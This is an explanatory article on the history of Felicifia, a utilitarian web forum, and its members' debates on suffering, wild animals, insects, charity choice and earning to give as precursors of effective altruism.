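# Felicifia, the utilitarian web forum, and its part in early effective altruism

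## What was Felicifia, who ran it, and why did it close?

Felicifia was a web forum where utilitarians discussed ethics and its practical consequences, such as which charities to fund, how much animals matter and what the far future might hold. It grew out of a blog that Seth Baum, later a researcher on global catastrophic risks, started in 2006. It ran as a discussion board at felicifia.org from October 2008 and stopped accepting new users in October 2014. Former members count it among the small communities that gave rise to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.

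Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. It is a form of consequentialism, which judges acts and policies by their results alone. Utilitarians rank those results by some aggregate of individual happiness or well-being (John Q, 2026, *Utilitarianism*). Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the view its classical form in 1789, proposed ranking them by something like arithmetic. His method scores each pleasure and pain that an act would cause by its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come, allows for the further pleasures and pains likely to follow, and adds up the scores for everyone affected. Baum named the blog after this procedure, the felicific calculus (Francini, 2020, *Complete archive of the Felicifia forum*).

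In 2008 effective altruism had no name and no institutions of its own. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on the risks of superhuman AI, had existed since 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Two former investment analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, had founded GiveWell in 2007 to research charities and recommend a few of them to donors. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, opened in 2009, some months after Felicifia's relaunch. *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (Anthis 2022) gives its founding date as 2006, but that date fits Overcoming Bias, the group blog from which LessWrong grew. The label "effective altruism" came later. Rice's *Timeline of effective altruism* gives 5 December 2011 as the date of the vote that chose "Centre for Effective Altruism" as the name of an Oxford umbrella charity. The voters did not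 expect the term to catch on for the movement.

### From a blog to a discussion board

Baum published the first post at felicifia.blogspot.com, a single-author blog, on 3 September 2006, according to the *Timeline of Felicifia*, an online chronology. In December Baum moved to felicifia.com and let other people write there too. The month is somewhat uncertain. *Felicifia*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, dates the group site's creation to between late 2006 and early 2007, but its notes cite a welcome post by Baum from 24 September 2006, which Baum may have carried over from the blog. The group site, Old Felicifia, ran on SoapBlox, software for community blogs on which members posted "diaries" and other members commented underneath. The *Timeline of Felicifia* also connects the site's launch with David Pearce, a British philosopher best known for arguing that biotechnology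 should be used to abolish suffering.

By August 2008 activity on the site had died down, and Baum opened a discussion about its future, including the option of starting again on different software. In September Sasha Cooper, posting as Jinksy, went through the available forum packages, and that autumn Cooper and Ryan Carey launched a new board on phpBB, which is free forum software. The *Timeline of Felicifia* gives the month as October, with a question mark. October is very likely right, because member profiles in the surviving archive show that Carey and a fellow administrator who posted as Arepo both joined on 5 October 2008, and that other regulars signed up within the week.

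None of the new administrators was an established figure. Carey (2012), in *Drawing my adminsitrative role at Felicifia to a close*, recalled having just started medical school in Melbourne when Baum, who was retiring the old site, looked for "a couple of young upstarts" to keep things going. Carey had only recently begun to read Felicifia and a year or two earlier had hardly known what utilitarianism meant. James Evans, who lived in North Carolina, provided technical support, and the board ran on Pearce's servers. Evans rarely posted, with only nine posts in the archive.

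Accounts of when Old Felicifia ended differ by three years, mostly because they date different events. The earliest date, around 2007, must refer to the decline in conversation, because the site was still up in August 2008, when Baum asked what should become of it. According to the *Felicifia* wiki entry, users abandoned the old site shortly after the 2008 relaunch. The website closed in 2010, by which time its main visitors were spammers, according to the abstract of Brian Tomasik's *History of Old Felicifia* (2018). Tomasik, an essayist on suffering, was one of the new board's most active members and is well placed to know. The date also fits with Carey moving the new board's wiki to felicifia.com, the old forum's address, in July 2011. A restored copy of the old site appeared in 2012 but soon failed for technical reasons.

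### How the board worked

Felicifia was a phpBB board, where members opened threads under fixed headings, replies appeared in chronological order, and anyone could read without an account. It had headings for applied ethics and for philanthropy, and one called "Utilitarian future" for life extension, superhuman AI and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. General discussion had the motto "Whether it's pushpin, poetry or neither, you can discuss it here." The motto plays on Bentham's claim that the children's game of push-pin is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure.

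The founders spent part of the first autumn working out who the forum was for. Arepo (2008) opened the thread *Felicifia taglines* on 29 October to find a slogan, starting from "Where compassion meets logic". "Compassion" was soon replaced by "empathy", because Arepo found the first word woolly and Carey found it overdramatic. "Logic" was preferred to "reason" because anyone with a crazy view can claim reason for it. Arepo then listed what a slogan should convey. Consequentialists of every variety should feel welcome, since they had no other forum on the web, and people with utilitarian sympathies should be able to talk about whatever they liked. The slogan should also present utilitarianism as what remains without the extra "moral scaffolding" of other theories, much as atheism is the absence of theism.

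The slogans reflected a disagreement between Carey and Arepo about non-utilitarians. Carey wanted them on the forum because they would keep members in touch with how other people think, and their opposing views would force better arguments. Arepo agreed that nobody should be shut out, but worried that so few people called themselves consequentialists that even well-meaning critics, arriving one at a time, could end up outnumbering the members of a small forum. Nobody could then ask about income redistribution or genetically modified crops without first defending utilitarianism itself. Arepo's models were the big atheist forums, which remained atheist forums while having religious members and, in some cases, religious moderators. Carey came round to giving arguments about whether utilitarianism is true their own place, so that threads on its applications could take it for granted.

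The thread petered out in March 2009 without producing a slogan, leaving a list of some sixty candidate words and phrases, including "searchlight", "atavism" and "magnifying glass". The division of labour matters more than the slogan because it let members treat the theory as settled and spend their time on its implications.

Felicifia's members did not treat the details of utilitarianism as settled. In October 2008, Arepo (2008) posted *Utilitarianism: assumptions*, a shared statement of what utilitarians take for granted, and asked for corrections in the form of a specific change of wording followed by a reason. TraderJoe, an early member, suggested starting with the humans now alive and leaving the standing of animals for much later, but the board's later threads did not follow that suggestion.

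The forum attracted some critics, but not many. As late as October 2013, a newcomer sorted objections to utilitarianism into types in a first post, *Categorizing objections to Utilitarianism* (Reay, 2013). A regular called DanielLC replied with an objection Reay had left out, that the theory is simply wrong because one should not think of people as tools. The tone seems to have stayed mild. Arepo wrote in 2012 that the board had not had a single flame war since it began, and Peter Hurford, who was about to take over as administrator, thought it needed no moderation beyond the removal of spam. Administrators have an interest in saying such things, but they said them in front of the members, and the only replies were jokes.

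Some of the administrators' work was closer to mentoring. One of Carey's favorite parts of the job was helping young utilitarians with decisions such as which degree to choose. In December 2010, Carey also proposed a wiki to collect reference material that was scattered across threads. Carey and Evans launched it the following April.

Measured in active members, Felicifia was tiny. The archive shows a lifetime total beside each name, and a handful of people account for a great deal of the writing:

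| Member | Joined | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Tomasik | October 2008 | 1,130 |
| Arepo | October 2008 | 1,065 |
| DanielLC | October 2008 | 703 |
| Ryan Carey | October 2008 | 682 |
| Peter Hurford | July 2012 | 410 |
| Ruairi | May 2011 | 392 |

The site's upkeep was informal. In February 2012, Tomasik (2012) pointed out in *Felicifia backups* that the Internet Archive had saved the site only six times in 2011 and not at all since July, and asked what would survive if felicifia.org ever shut down. Evans replied two weeks later that the database was backed up weekly with a copy kept elsewhere, advised making extra copies by hand, and offered the password to anyone who emailed. Carey promised to make a copy soon and, a month later, after a reminder from Tomasik, had copied both the forum and the wiki.

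### The pull of Facebook

Carey resigned on 14 October 2012, giving personal reasons in a farewell post. Carey was finishing a medical degree, was about to start work as a doctor, and would have less time. Carey added that somebody would eventually have to weigh the usefulness of the site against what else its volunteers could be doing. People who replied took up that question at once, because utilitarians now had somewhere else to talk.

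Tomasik conceded that the growth of discussion on Facebook made a separate forum less essential. But search engines did not index Facebook threads, as far as Tomasik knew, and some groups, including the main one for utilitarianism, were closed to the public. Tomasik thought Felicifia was worth "a substantial number of dollars per year" until that changed. Arepo made a similar case and also disliked depending on Mark Zuckerberg's whims. Arepo thought that posting on Facebook was much easier, especially for people already in the habit, but that posting on Felicifia did more good. Arepo was in effect describing a collective action problem, in which each member saves a little effort by writing on Facebook and later readers never find the discussion.

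Anthis was a ninth-grader in rural Texas who discovered utilitarianism around 2008 through a web search on a dial-up connection, and came across Felicifia soon afterwards. A web search could not have led Anthis to discussions in a closed Facebook group.

Hurford's argument was about content. Felicifia seemed to Hurford to be the only one of the new effective altruism groups truly committed to utilitarianism, and the only one apart from an animal charity project to reject speciesism, which is giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. The Facebook group seemed less concerned with animals and with donating, but Hurford allowed that Felicifia's views might just be "a small fish in a larger pond".

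Hurford, a student at Denison University in Ohio who had joined only that July, knew some PHP and volunteered to help. Within days Tomasik reported that Hurford would be the main administrator. Carey (2012) formally announced the appointment on 5 November in *New Administrator*. Carey, Arepo and Tomasik stayed on in support, and Evans and Pearce continued to provide the hosting. Hurford's first problem was spam. Arepo described the board as "under siege from spambots", and Hurford had no plan yet beyond deleting their posts as they were spotted. Carey suggested updating the forum software, which was already on Hurford's list.

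The farewell thread may overstate how far the board had declined by then. Anthis writes that most of the community moved to social media around 2011 and 2012, and a Facebook group called "Effective Altruists", created in November 2012, eventually became the main place for discussion. Yet Hurford wrote all 410 of those posts after July 2012. The board also numbered its posts in sequence. One that the *Timeline of Felicifia* dates to July 2011 is number 3,178, and the numbers in the archive run past 9,300. Some of those numbers must have belonged to deleted spam, but a good deal of Felicifia's conversation probably still took place during or after the reported move. Facebook probably took most of the movement's growth while a core of regulars kept writing on the board for some time.

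### The closure of 2014

In October 2014 Hurford announced that Felicifia would accept no new users. The *Timeline of Felicifia* records the decision but gives no reason for it. The complaints about Facebook and spam date from 2012, too long before the decision to establish why it was made.

The Effective Altruism Forum may have made Felicifia redundant. Carey ran the new forum, which opened on 10 September 2014, a month before the announcement. When the Centre for Effective Altruism took it over in 2017, *Changes to the EA Forum* thanked Carey for founding it and named Hurford among those who had maintained it. The forum also offered much of what Felicifia's defenders had missed on Facebook. In *10 reasons to explore the new Effective Altruism Forum*, written in October 2014, Carey promised threaded comments and a searchable archive, and complained that discussion had until then been "very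 fragmented". The new forum drew 36 posts in its first three weeks, whereas the invitation-only blog previously at the same address had averaged one every ten weeks.

Still, nobody presented the new site as Felicifia's replacement. *Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum* compares it at length with LessWrong, whose code it used, and mentions the movement's Facebook and Reddit pages, but not Felicifia. Registration may also have been closed simply to stop spam. Spambots have to register before they can post, so closing registration is an easy way for a volunteer to keep them out, and it makes most sense on a board where few real people are still signing up. Both explanations may be true.

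The new forum was for people who wanted to do good effectively, whatever their moral theory. According to its announcement, anyone keen on decision theory or the technical side of AI was expected to go to LessWrong. On Felicifia, people who could take utilitarianism as given had discussed those subjects on the same board as the ethics of insects and the choice of charities.

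## What did members argue about suffering, in people, wild animals and insects?

Felicifia's members broadly agreed on adding up everyone's well-being, but they disagreed about the exchange rate, meaning how much happiness it takes to outweigh a given amount of suffering. On the symmetrical view, which philosophers call classical utilitarianism, happiness and suffering of the same intensity and length cancel out. Some members still added the two together but set a steep exchange rate, so that it might take years of contentment to outweigh a minute of torture. Negative utilitarianism is the family of views that prioritize reducing suffering over increasing happiness. In its standard form, according to the EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism*, an act is right only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative, so happiness does not count.

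An example shows where these views differ. Suppose someone could create one of two worlds, or create nothing, which scores zero. Both worlds contain 10 units of suffering, but the smaller has 1,000 units of happiness and the larger has 10,000.

| View | Smaller world | Larger world |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical | 1,000 − 10 = +990 | 10,000 − 10 = +9,990 |
| Exchange rate of 200 to 1 | 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000 | 10,000 − 2,000 = +8,000 |
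| Standard negative utilitarianism | −10 | −10 |

Someone with the steep exchange rate rejects the smaller world but accepts the larger one, while a strict negative utilitarian rejects both, no matter how much happiness they contain.

A member called spindoctor, who joined Felicifia in December 2009, started a thread called "Extreme and minor suffering" within three months. Tomasik, who first wrote on the board as Alan Dawrst, had for years accepted that enough happiness could in principle outweigh any suffering, though the amount needed would be very large, and called this position "negative-leaning" utilitarianism. In *Am I NLU or NU?*, written in March 2013, Tomasik (2013) reported no longer being sure of this position, and in one passage wrote as a "tentative NU" (negative utilitarian). That label does not fit the earlier posts.

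Tomasik's trouble was a set of four convictions that cannot all be true:

- Badness grows in proportion to how long suffering lasts and how many minds undergo it.
- For any intensity of suffering, a large enough amount of slightly milder suffering is worse. Enough minutes in lava at 999.9 degrees are worse than one minute at 1,000.
- Small pains, such as waking to an alarm clock, are worth accepting for enough extra days with a good friend.
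- Nothing could make up for a day in hell, by which Tomasik meant something like drowning in lava with the capacity for pain intact.

The conflict comes from a chain of comparisons. A much longer spell of slightly milder pain is worse than the day in hell, and an even longer spell of still milder pain is worse again. After enough steps, the pain is no more intense than the annoyance of an alarm clock, though there is an enormous amount of it, and enough happiness outweighs it. Since every step made things worse, the same happiness must also outweigh the day in hell.

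Hedonic Treader, a regular, told Tomasik to drop the conviction about hell, because neurons fire at finite rates and pain must therefore be finite. Arepo asked whether Tomasik would accept a picosecond in hell in exchange for a thousand years of bliss. Afterwards, Tomasik could choose either oblivion or another picosecond in hell in exchange for as many more years of bliss as Tomasik liked. Tomasik replied that a picosecond is too short to be an experience, but would have refused even a fraction of a second. Hedonic Treader would have worked "really hard" to get such an offer.

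Pablo Stafforini, a member in Oxford, thought the conviction about hell rested on a kind of illusion. The worst pains people can remember or imagine are far more intense than the best pleasures they can. The evolutionary reason is that animals meet more things they must avoid than things they must approach. People who weigh hell against heaven therefore imagine hell more vividly. Stafforini compared them to someone who decides how much of one food to trade for another, then learns that a drink had dulled their palate before they tasted one of the foods, and so should revise the rate of exchange.

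Tomasik answered that this drink was a permanent part of who Tomasik was, and that weighing a pain against a pleasure is a moral decision, not a factual one. Stafforini pointed out that people can judge one sound to be about twice as loud as another without making a moral decision, and saw no reason why they could not compare pains in the same way, and then pains with pleasures. If pains and pleasures do share a common scale of intensity, a steep exchange rate between them needs some justification beyond how intense the experiences are. Otherwise everybody has to choose a rate, including anyone who counts them one-to-one.

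Tomasik thought the choice between a steep rate and negative utilitarianism made little practical difference. Vast computing power could simulate a great deal of bliss, but some of it might simulate torture, and people with either view would oppose building it for the bliss alone. Hedonic Treader's counterexample for the symmetrical view was a 10% chance of an invention that produces pleasure a tenth as intense as agony and is used thousands of times more often than agony occurs. At a thousand times as often, the expected happiness is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 10 units for each unit of agony, which is more than enough to outweigh the agony at a rate of one to one but far too little at 200 to 1.

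Critics of negative utilitarianism often say that it would forbid creating a heavenly world if that meant someone suffered a pinprick. Tomasik replied that heaven has no moral claim to exist, because nobody in an empty world misses it, so the pinprick need not be terrible to outweigh it. Critics also object that the theory seems to permit painless killing. In the thread *Negative Average Preference Utilitarianism*, members discussed an article by Roger Chao, who brought people's preferences into the theory partly to avoid approving the painless killing of a hermit unknown to the world. One member suspected that Chao had started from the conclusion and built the theory to fit it.

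The argument also went on outside Felicifia. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that he was surprised that friends in effective altruism held a view that mainstream philosophers dismiss. Simon Knutsson (2016) replied that Ord had made strong claims without the necessary caveats and without pointing readers to published work that challenges them.

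### Wild animals

Hunger, disease, predation and early death cause a great deal of suffering in nature, and Tomasik was the board's main advocate for taking it seriously. Tomasik's essay *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* sets out the case. In the thread *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?*, spindoctor (2010) wrote that a couple of pages by Tomasik had been enough to convince them that this was one of the key ethical questions. The thread opened on 2 March 2010 with a proposal for a group to spread the idea. spindoctor guessed that fewer than a hundred people were then committed to it, and that a thousand would make its future much safer.

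As evidence that the public might be persuaded, spindoctor described a BBC cameraman's distress at filming Komodo dragons as they waited days for a wounded cow to weaken. Another BBC cameraman had freed a penguin from a hole in the snow, breaking the rule against intervening. In 2009, a photograph of a firefighter giving water to a burned koala had spread around the world.

Arepo replied the same day that utilitarians would accept the idea in principle, but listed five obstacles to its catching on. Large interventions in nature have notoriously unpredictable effects, and killing off predators can lead to population booms followed by famine and disease. Few nature lovers care about spiders, and all of spindoctor's examples were appealing animals. Many predators are also appealing, or at least "noble". People may also benefit from keeping predators, which are among the most complex animals,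 because scientists could learn from them. Finally, utilitarians themselves could reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether wild animals' lives contain more happiness or more suffering.

Gee Joe, a vegan member from Spain, was more worried about reputation. Critics already used Peter Singer's remarks on infanticide to dismiss his arguments about poverty and factory farms, and Gee Joe thought talk of rescuing wildlife would give them another excuse. Gee Joe also doubted that people who would not give up beef would pay for the health care of wild cattle. Gee Joe advised raising the subject, but much less often than the treatment of farm animals.

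In reply, spindoctor said that moral progress has no fixed direction. Future people might become vegans and still think that humans should help animals in their care but leave nature pristine, so somebody had to start early, even without the technology to act. According to spindoctor, the group could discuss things like genetic engineering to block pain, and would not be proposing to declaw tigers. Arepo thought the risk of the idea dying out was minuscule, because concern for wild animals follows from utilitarianism and would last as long as utilitarianism did. Newer to the theory, spindoctor deferred to Arepo on this.

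Tomasik, who arrived in April, was not reassured. Arepo's argument depends on utilitarians having a say in the future, and Tomasik had been reading what other animal advocates wrote. On many forums they said that nature balances itself, or that people have no duty to relieve suffering they did not cause. Jesper Östman, another member, had noticed something similar among utilitarians: some of the vegans resisted the concern about wild animals, while those who thought eating meat might be justified accepted it at once. Tomasik feared that campaigns for vegetarianism would mostly recruit people who wanted wilderness left alone. The posts he quoted came from whoever happened to write on those forums, so they can't establish how common the attitude was, but they do show that some animal advocates did not extend their concern to wild animals.

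Total welfare in nature is the average animal's welfare multiplied by the number of animals, so more animals make the world better if the average life is good and worse if it is bad. If it is good, a utilitarian might even favour, in Arepo's example, "haphazardly seeding the universe with life". Whether a life counts as good also depends on the exchange rate between suffering and happiness. A few pleasant weeks followed by death in a predator's jaws may come out positive at one-to-one and deeply negative at 200 to 1.

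Arepo expected the balance to be negative and suggested that the most realistic solution might be to wipe out most or all non-human life, once technology allowed people to do without it, though Arepo found this "very emotionally unpalatable". Tomasik also expected that the best long-run option would be to replace nature with happier uses of the same resources. In January 2013 Tomasik applied this reasoning to daily life, writing that wasting paper towels might be good, because deforestation may leave fewer animals to suffer, but that leaving the lights on was probably bad, because global warming would probably increase the number of insects. Tomasik stressed that these answers were very uncertain.

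Some objections came from people who did not share the premise. Tomasik quoted the environmental ethicist Ned Hettinger, who held that respecting nature includes respecting the painful killings that sustain life. An activist on another forum conceded that the logic was sound, but found the thought of cementing over grassland distressing and chose to work on human cruelty instead. Arepo's own objections, which should trouble a utilitarian more, were that interventions in ecosystems go wrong in ways nobody foresees and that the proposal depends on an estimate of animals' welfare. If the estimate is wrong, carrying out the proposal would destroy an enormous amount of happiness.

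Tomasik based the estimate mainly on the fact that in most species parents have hundreds or thousands of offspring, nearly all of which die before maturity. He also cited the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, whose *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995) used an evolutionary model to argue that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Ng and Zach Groff found an error in that model, and the corrected version doesn't settle which of the two predominates. The correction doesn't affect the argument from early deaths, but that argument needs a further premise about how much a very young fish or insect can feel.

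Hedonic Treader had questioned that premise in 2013. Pain helps an animal learn, but an animal with a day to live has little use for learning, so natural selection might make short-lived species feel less pain. Tomasik thought this was at most weak evidence that such animals are less likely to be sentient. Selection might equally leave them without any limit on their pain, because trauma can't impair the later life of an animal that is about to die.

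By then Tomasik's priority had shifted from wildlife on Earth to stopping future people from spreading it to other planets or into simulations. This also answered Hurford's complaint that the cause, unlike vegetarianism, gave supporters nothing to do, because nobody needs to understand ecology to refrain from creating more wildlife. Tomasik thought a new organization could do excellent work with one employee on $25,000 a year, and would still do worthwhile work with 500 people and $15 million. In April 2014 a member, Daniel Dorado, posted a link to Animal Ethics, a new group whose scope included wild animals. Tomasik wrote, "Yes, it finally happened."

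### Insects

biznor (2010) started the thread *Do insects feel pain?* by asking whether it was cruel to kill crickets in the freezer. biznor planned to replace meat with insects and had bought some crickets at a pet store. biznor had read a claim on a website that insects have no nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to injury, and that an insect whose leg snaps off calmly limps away.

Tomasik replied by quoting at length from a review by Jane Smith. Researchers had found nociceptors in leeches, and drugs related to morphine changed how honeybees and praying mantises responded to harmful stimuli. Leeches are not insects, so this did not quite refute the website's claim, but it made such confidence hard to defend. The evidence has since grown stronger. In a 2022 review of neural and behavioural studies, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues found strong evidence of pain in adult flies, mosquitoes,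 cockroaches and termites.

Tomasik argued from expected value, multiplying how bad something would be by the chance that it is real. He put the number of insects at 10<sup>18</sup>, a billion billion. If there is a 1% chance that insects feel anything, and each would then feel a thousandth as much as a person, the expected total is 10<sup>18</sup> × 0.01 × 0.001, or 10<sup>13</sup> human equivalents. That is more than a thousand times the number of people alive, so even a small probability that insects feel can make them dominate the calculation.

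In the wild-animal thread, Arepo had objected to this way of putting it, because there is no single figure for how much an insect would feel if it felt anything. All the world's insects together might feel less than one vole, or one insect might feel as much as a person, though Arepo could barely imagine that. Arepo thought the low end much more likely, since nobody had strong evidence that insects feel anything and their tasks seem too simple to require emotion. Arepo added that insects might also have pleasures, and thought the question worth considering but not worth treating as "a black hole for resources".

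Arepo's argument works only if the probabilities fall fast enough. Suppose someone is 99.99% confident in the vole estimate and assigns the remaining 0.01% to the possibility of a thousandth of a human's feeling. The expected total is still 10<sup>11</sup> human equivalents, more than ten times the human population. To keep the total small, each tenfold increase in the supposed feeling has to be more than ten times less likely. Arepo said that the probability falls as the supposed feeling rises, but did not say how steeply.

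DanielLC had another reason for a low estimate. If insects had rich experiences, they would have nearly all the experiences in the world, and anyone born human would be extraordinarily lucky. He therefore took being human as some evidence that insects feel little. He explained this to Ruairi in one sentence, which Ruairi did not understand. Philosophers still dispute the reasoning.

That exchange took place in August 2011, after Ruairi had begun emailing strangers to ask what insects feel (Ruairi, 2011, *pesticides and the possibility of insect suffering*). DanielLC suggested defining pain as whatever punishes an animal in conditioning. By this test, an insect that can learn can feel pain. Ruairi was delighted and put the idea to Torbjörn Tännsjö, a Swedish utilitarian philosopher, who guessed that pain requires a cortex and pointed out that even computer programs can learn from experience.

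Tomasik agreed with Tännsjö about learning. People with blindsight respond to things they aren't aware of seeing, and an animal might likewise respond to injury without being aware of it. Tomasik thought the important question was whether a creature is aware of its own states as good or bad. DanielLC asked whether people stop being conscious when they are not thinking about their consciousness. Tomasik said no, because they remain aware of their emotions, but he could not say exactly what that awareness consists of. Ruairi had also heard that some insects keep eating while something eats them. Tomasik called this one of the best arguments against insect pain, but suggested that an insect may be insensitive to one kind of damage and not to others, just as radiation can kill a person painlessly.

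These arguments did not lead to a simple rule about what to eat. Tomasik told biznor that a few well-kept crickets probably mattered less than the insects that farmers kill with pesticides to grow other food. He added that even those deaths were not obviously bad, given how harsh life in the wild is. He recommended killing biznor's crickets by crushing them as quickly as possible.

### The poor meat eater problem

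Jesper Östman joined the board on 26 October 2009 and that day posted *The poor meat eater problem* (Östman, 2009), which raised a difficulty for anyone who cared about both poor people and animals. Charities that save lives or raise incomes leave more people able to buy meat. Much of that meat may come from factory farms, where animals suffer a great deal, and the added suffering could exceed the good done for the people. According to the EA Forum's *Meat-eating problem*, this thread appears to contain the first explicit statement of the problem.

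One answer in Östman's thread was to choose other ways of helping, since some kinds of aid may not increase meat consumption. Members also discussed population control, which would limit the number of future meat eaters. In both replies, members accepted that the effect on animals counts and looked for charity that avoids it, rather than disputing the reasoning.

In spindoctor's wild-animal thread, members argued about whether farm animals have lives worth living. Beef cattle in Australia live on pasture, with food and no predators, and spindoctor thought their lives probably contained more happiness than suffering. They would not exist if people didn't eat them. Arepo called this argument the "logic of the larder" and raised several objections. Raising cattle produces more carbon emissions than growing crops and uses resources that could support happier beings, including people. And if a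 cow's ordinary day is close to neutral, a frightening death could make its life negative overall. Carey accepted the logic for a hypothetical world with cheap meat from happy animals, but thought no such meat existed.

The kind of animal product also matters. Tomasik noted that a dairy cow gives 16 to 20 litres of milk a day, while a hen suffers for about a day to produce one egg. A family that spends a higher income on milk therefore adds far less suffering than one that spends it on eggs. Arepo's and Tomasik's view of nature also affects the total, because farms and towns displace wild animals. If those animals' lives are bad, displacing them is a reason in favour of saving human lives, and it might cancel out the harm on the farms.

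In 2015, Kyle Bogosian estimated that an extra $1,000 a year for a relatively poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering. The estimate, cited on the EA Forum, comes with a warning not to take the figures literally.

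## Where did members think money should go, and how did AI risk enter the debate?

Animal welfare was only one of the causes members considered funding. Arepo (2008), in *Preventing the most suffering*, listed six: poverty, the environment, overpopulation, animal welfare, and political change in democracies and in dictatorships. DanielLC noticed that the list left out threats to human survival. He suggested nuclear disarmament, the search for dangerous asteroids, a permanent space colony, and stopping research that might produce a virus able to wipe out humanity, but neither he nor Arepo mentioned AI.

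DanielLC wanted a separate thread for each cause, to work out how many dollars it took to buy a year of healthy life. A rougher test soon followed in a 2009 thread on choosing charities, where EmbraceUnity (Edward Miller) proposed judging causes by "Utility, Attainability, and Obscurity", an idea Miller had blogged about in 2008. In 2013, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell wrote about importance, tractability and neglectedness, which became effective altruism's usual test for comparing causes.

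| EmbraceUnity's term | Later term | What the later term asks |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Importance, or scale | How much good would solving the problem do? |
| Attainability | Tractability | How much progress would extra effort bring? |
| Obscurity | Neglectedness | How little money and work already goes to it? |

The first two pairs are near-synonyms, but the third is a looser match because a problem can be well known and still underfunded. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford mathematician, later defined the three terms so that multiplying them gives the good done by an extra dollar.

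The resemblance is probably a coincidence. One avid reader of Felicifia was about 90% confident that neither Karnofsky nor Cotton-Barratt had seen the thread, and put the chance that the idea reached either of them by word of mouth at perhaps 15%. Toby Ord read the forum and could have passed it on. Both numbers are guesses, but anyone comparing causes would be likely to ask the same three questions.

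### Poverty, animals or waiting

Most donors known to Felicifia members gave to charities in poor countries. In *Why people give to developing-world charities*, Pat (2012) could not see why, since animals far outnumber people and future beings will probably outnumber both. GiveWell had vetted some poverty charities, and no comparable body had vetted charities for other causes, but Pat thought that was a reason to fund research into those charities or wait for it. Pat also thought uncertainty about the far future did not favour poverty charities, because saving lives today also changes the far future unpredictably.

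A member called utilitymonster, who was affiliated with the Centre for Effective Altruism, gave the fullest answer. utilitymonster argued that a person who recovers from an illness works and trades with others, who trade with others in turn, so the benefit grows along with the economy. With growth of 2% a year, the benefit would be about seven times as large after a century and 380 times as large after three centuries. Helping a hen, in this view, produces no such growth. utilitymonster accepted that richer people eat more meat, but expected factory farming to end soon enough for the gains to outweigh the harm to animals.

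Pat replied that an investment which doubles every year for nine years and loses everything in the tenth is not a good investment. utilitymonster proposed multiplying the benefits by the probability that humanity survives. This preserves the case for helping people over animals unless the probability is tiny, but it doesn't settle whether a donor would do better to raise that probability. utilitymonster leaned towards raising it, and thought the best donation was to 80,000 Hours, an Oxford careers advice group.

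Tomasik thought animal advocacy compounds too, because new vegetarians become donors who pay for more advocacy. He also argued that humanity will get richer whether or not anyone prevents malaria, whereas concern for wild animals or sentient software might never arise unless somebody works on it. In reply, utilitymonster offered a thought experiment to anyone who wanted less wild-animal suffering on Earth. Two Romans want to destroy as much wilderness as possible. One burns forests and preaches against reverence for nature, while the other makes people more prosperous, and over two thousand years the second probably destroys more. Daniel Dorado answered that an anti-environmentalist charity would do better than either. Tomasik thought wildlife in space or in simulations mattered far more, and utilitymonster agreed that the compounding argument did not apply to those cases.

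Arepo defended the poverty charities on the quality of the evidence. If a donor starts out thinking the causes are about equally good, the one where researchers have already found the best organizations has an advantage. Pat compared this to the drunk who looks for his keys under the street lamp because that's where the light is.

Some members preferred not to give yet. "Yup. I am waiting," wrote Hedonic Treader. Two years earlier, utilitymonster (2010) had asked in *Utility Maximizing Investing* where to invest a little over $100,000 until the right cause became clearer. Tomasik granted that donations probably earn a better return than the stock market, since charities can use them to recruit more supporters, but he thought waiting could still be worthwhile because a donor might learn of something enormously better. Arepo objected that a donor who expects some research group to find a better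 charity could fund that group now, so that everyone else who is waiting can stop sooner.

Members argued less about splitting donations. In *Donation?*, veg_77 (2013) asked whether to divide a gift among several causes, and Sören Mind advised giving a large donation to a single charity. A private donor rarely gives enough to change how much good a charity can do with its next dollar, so the best charity for the donor's first dollar is usually also the best one for the rest.

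### Earning to give

Earning to give means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. The idea was older than the new board. Tomasik (2007) had argued for it in the Swarthmore College student newspaper, in *Making Money and Making Change Not Mutually Exclusive*. Tomasik reasoned that charities have limited budgets, so anyone Oxfam hires as a researcher takes a post that somebody else could have filled.

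The main discussion on Felicifia began when WeAreNow, a high-school student who had joined in January 2010, asked in *Utilitarian careers?* what a utilitarian with no particular strengths should do for a living. Arepo pointed to Tomasik's essay on the subject, and utilitymonster divided the options into getting rich and giving, influencing people, and doing research. To choose between the first two, utilitymonster asked whether donors could pay for more influencers than influencers could recruit donors. They thought research was the best choice only if neither donors nor influencers could get someone else to do it equally well. Their hunch was that finance was best, partly because a banker who converts one rich colleague may raise more than a professor who converts several students. Stafforini agreed and regretted "the mistake of becoming a philosopher".

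Carey, then a medical student, preferred persuasion, arguing that someone who turns two other people into committed utilitarians does twice as much good as they would by serving the needy directly. Tomasik agreed that most people undervalue spreading ideas, but pointed out that a donor can pay others to do it. He thought people should usually do what they are good at, but gave the exception of a meat packer one and a half times as good as anyone else, who would still earn more as a really bad investment banker.

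Arepo argued that the expected value of a career has to include the chance of staying interested in it, and that people who enjoy their work probably give away more of their pay. Arepo also worried that telling converts they must work long hours in a bank might put them off utilitarianism altogether. Stafforini thought that salaries vary more than motivation does, though he admitted that he had no data. Arepo conceded that finance had one advantage, because leaving a lucrative career is much easier than entering one late. WeAreNow provisionally settled on business, finance or economics.

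Others found that motivation mattered a lot. LunarLeo (2011), about to start at Brown University, had planned for years to go into investment banking but concluded in *I'm simply not cut out for it* that the life would be miserable and therefore unsuccessful. In *Burning Out*, redroseoil (2012) still thought finance was right but dreaded the hours and asked about other well-paid work. Two posts are little evidence of how often this happened, but both are what we would expect from Arepo's first objection.

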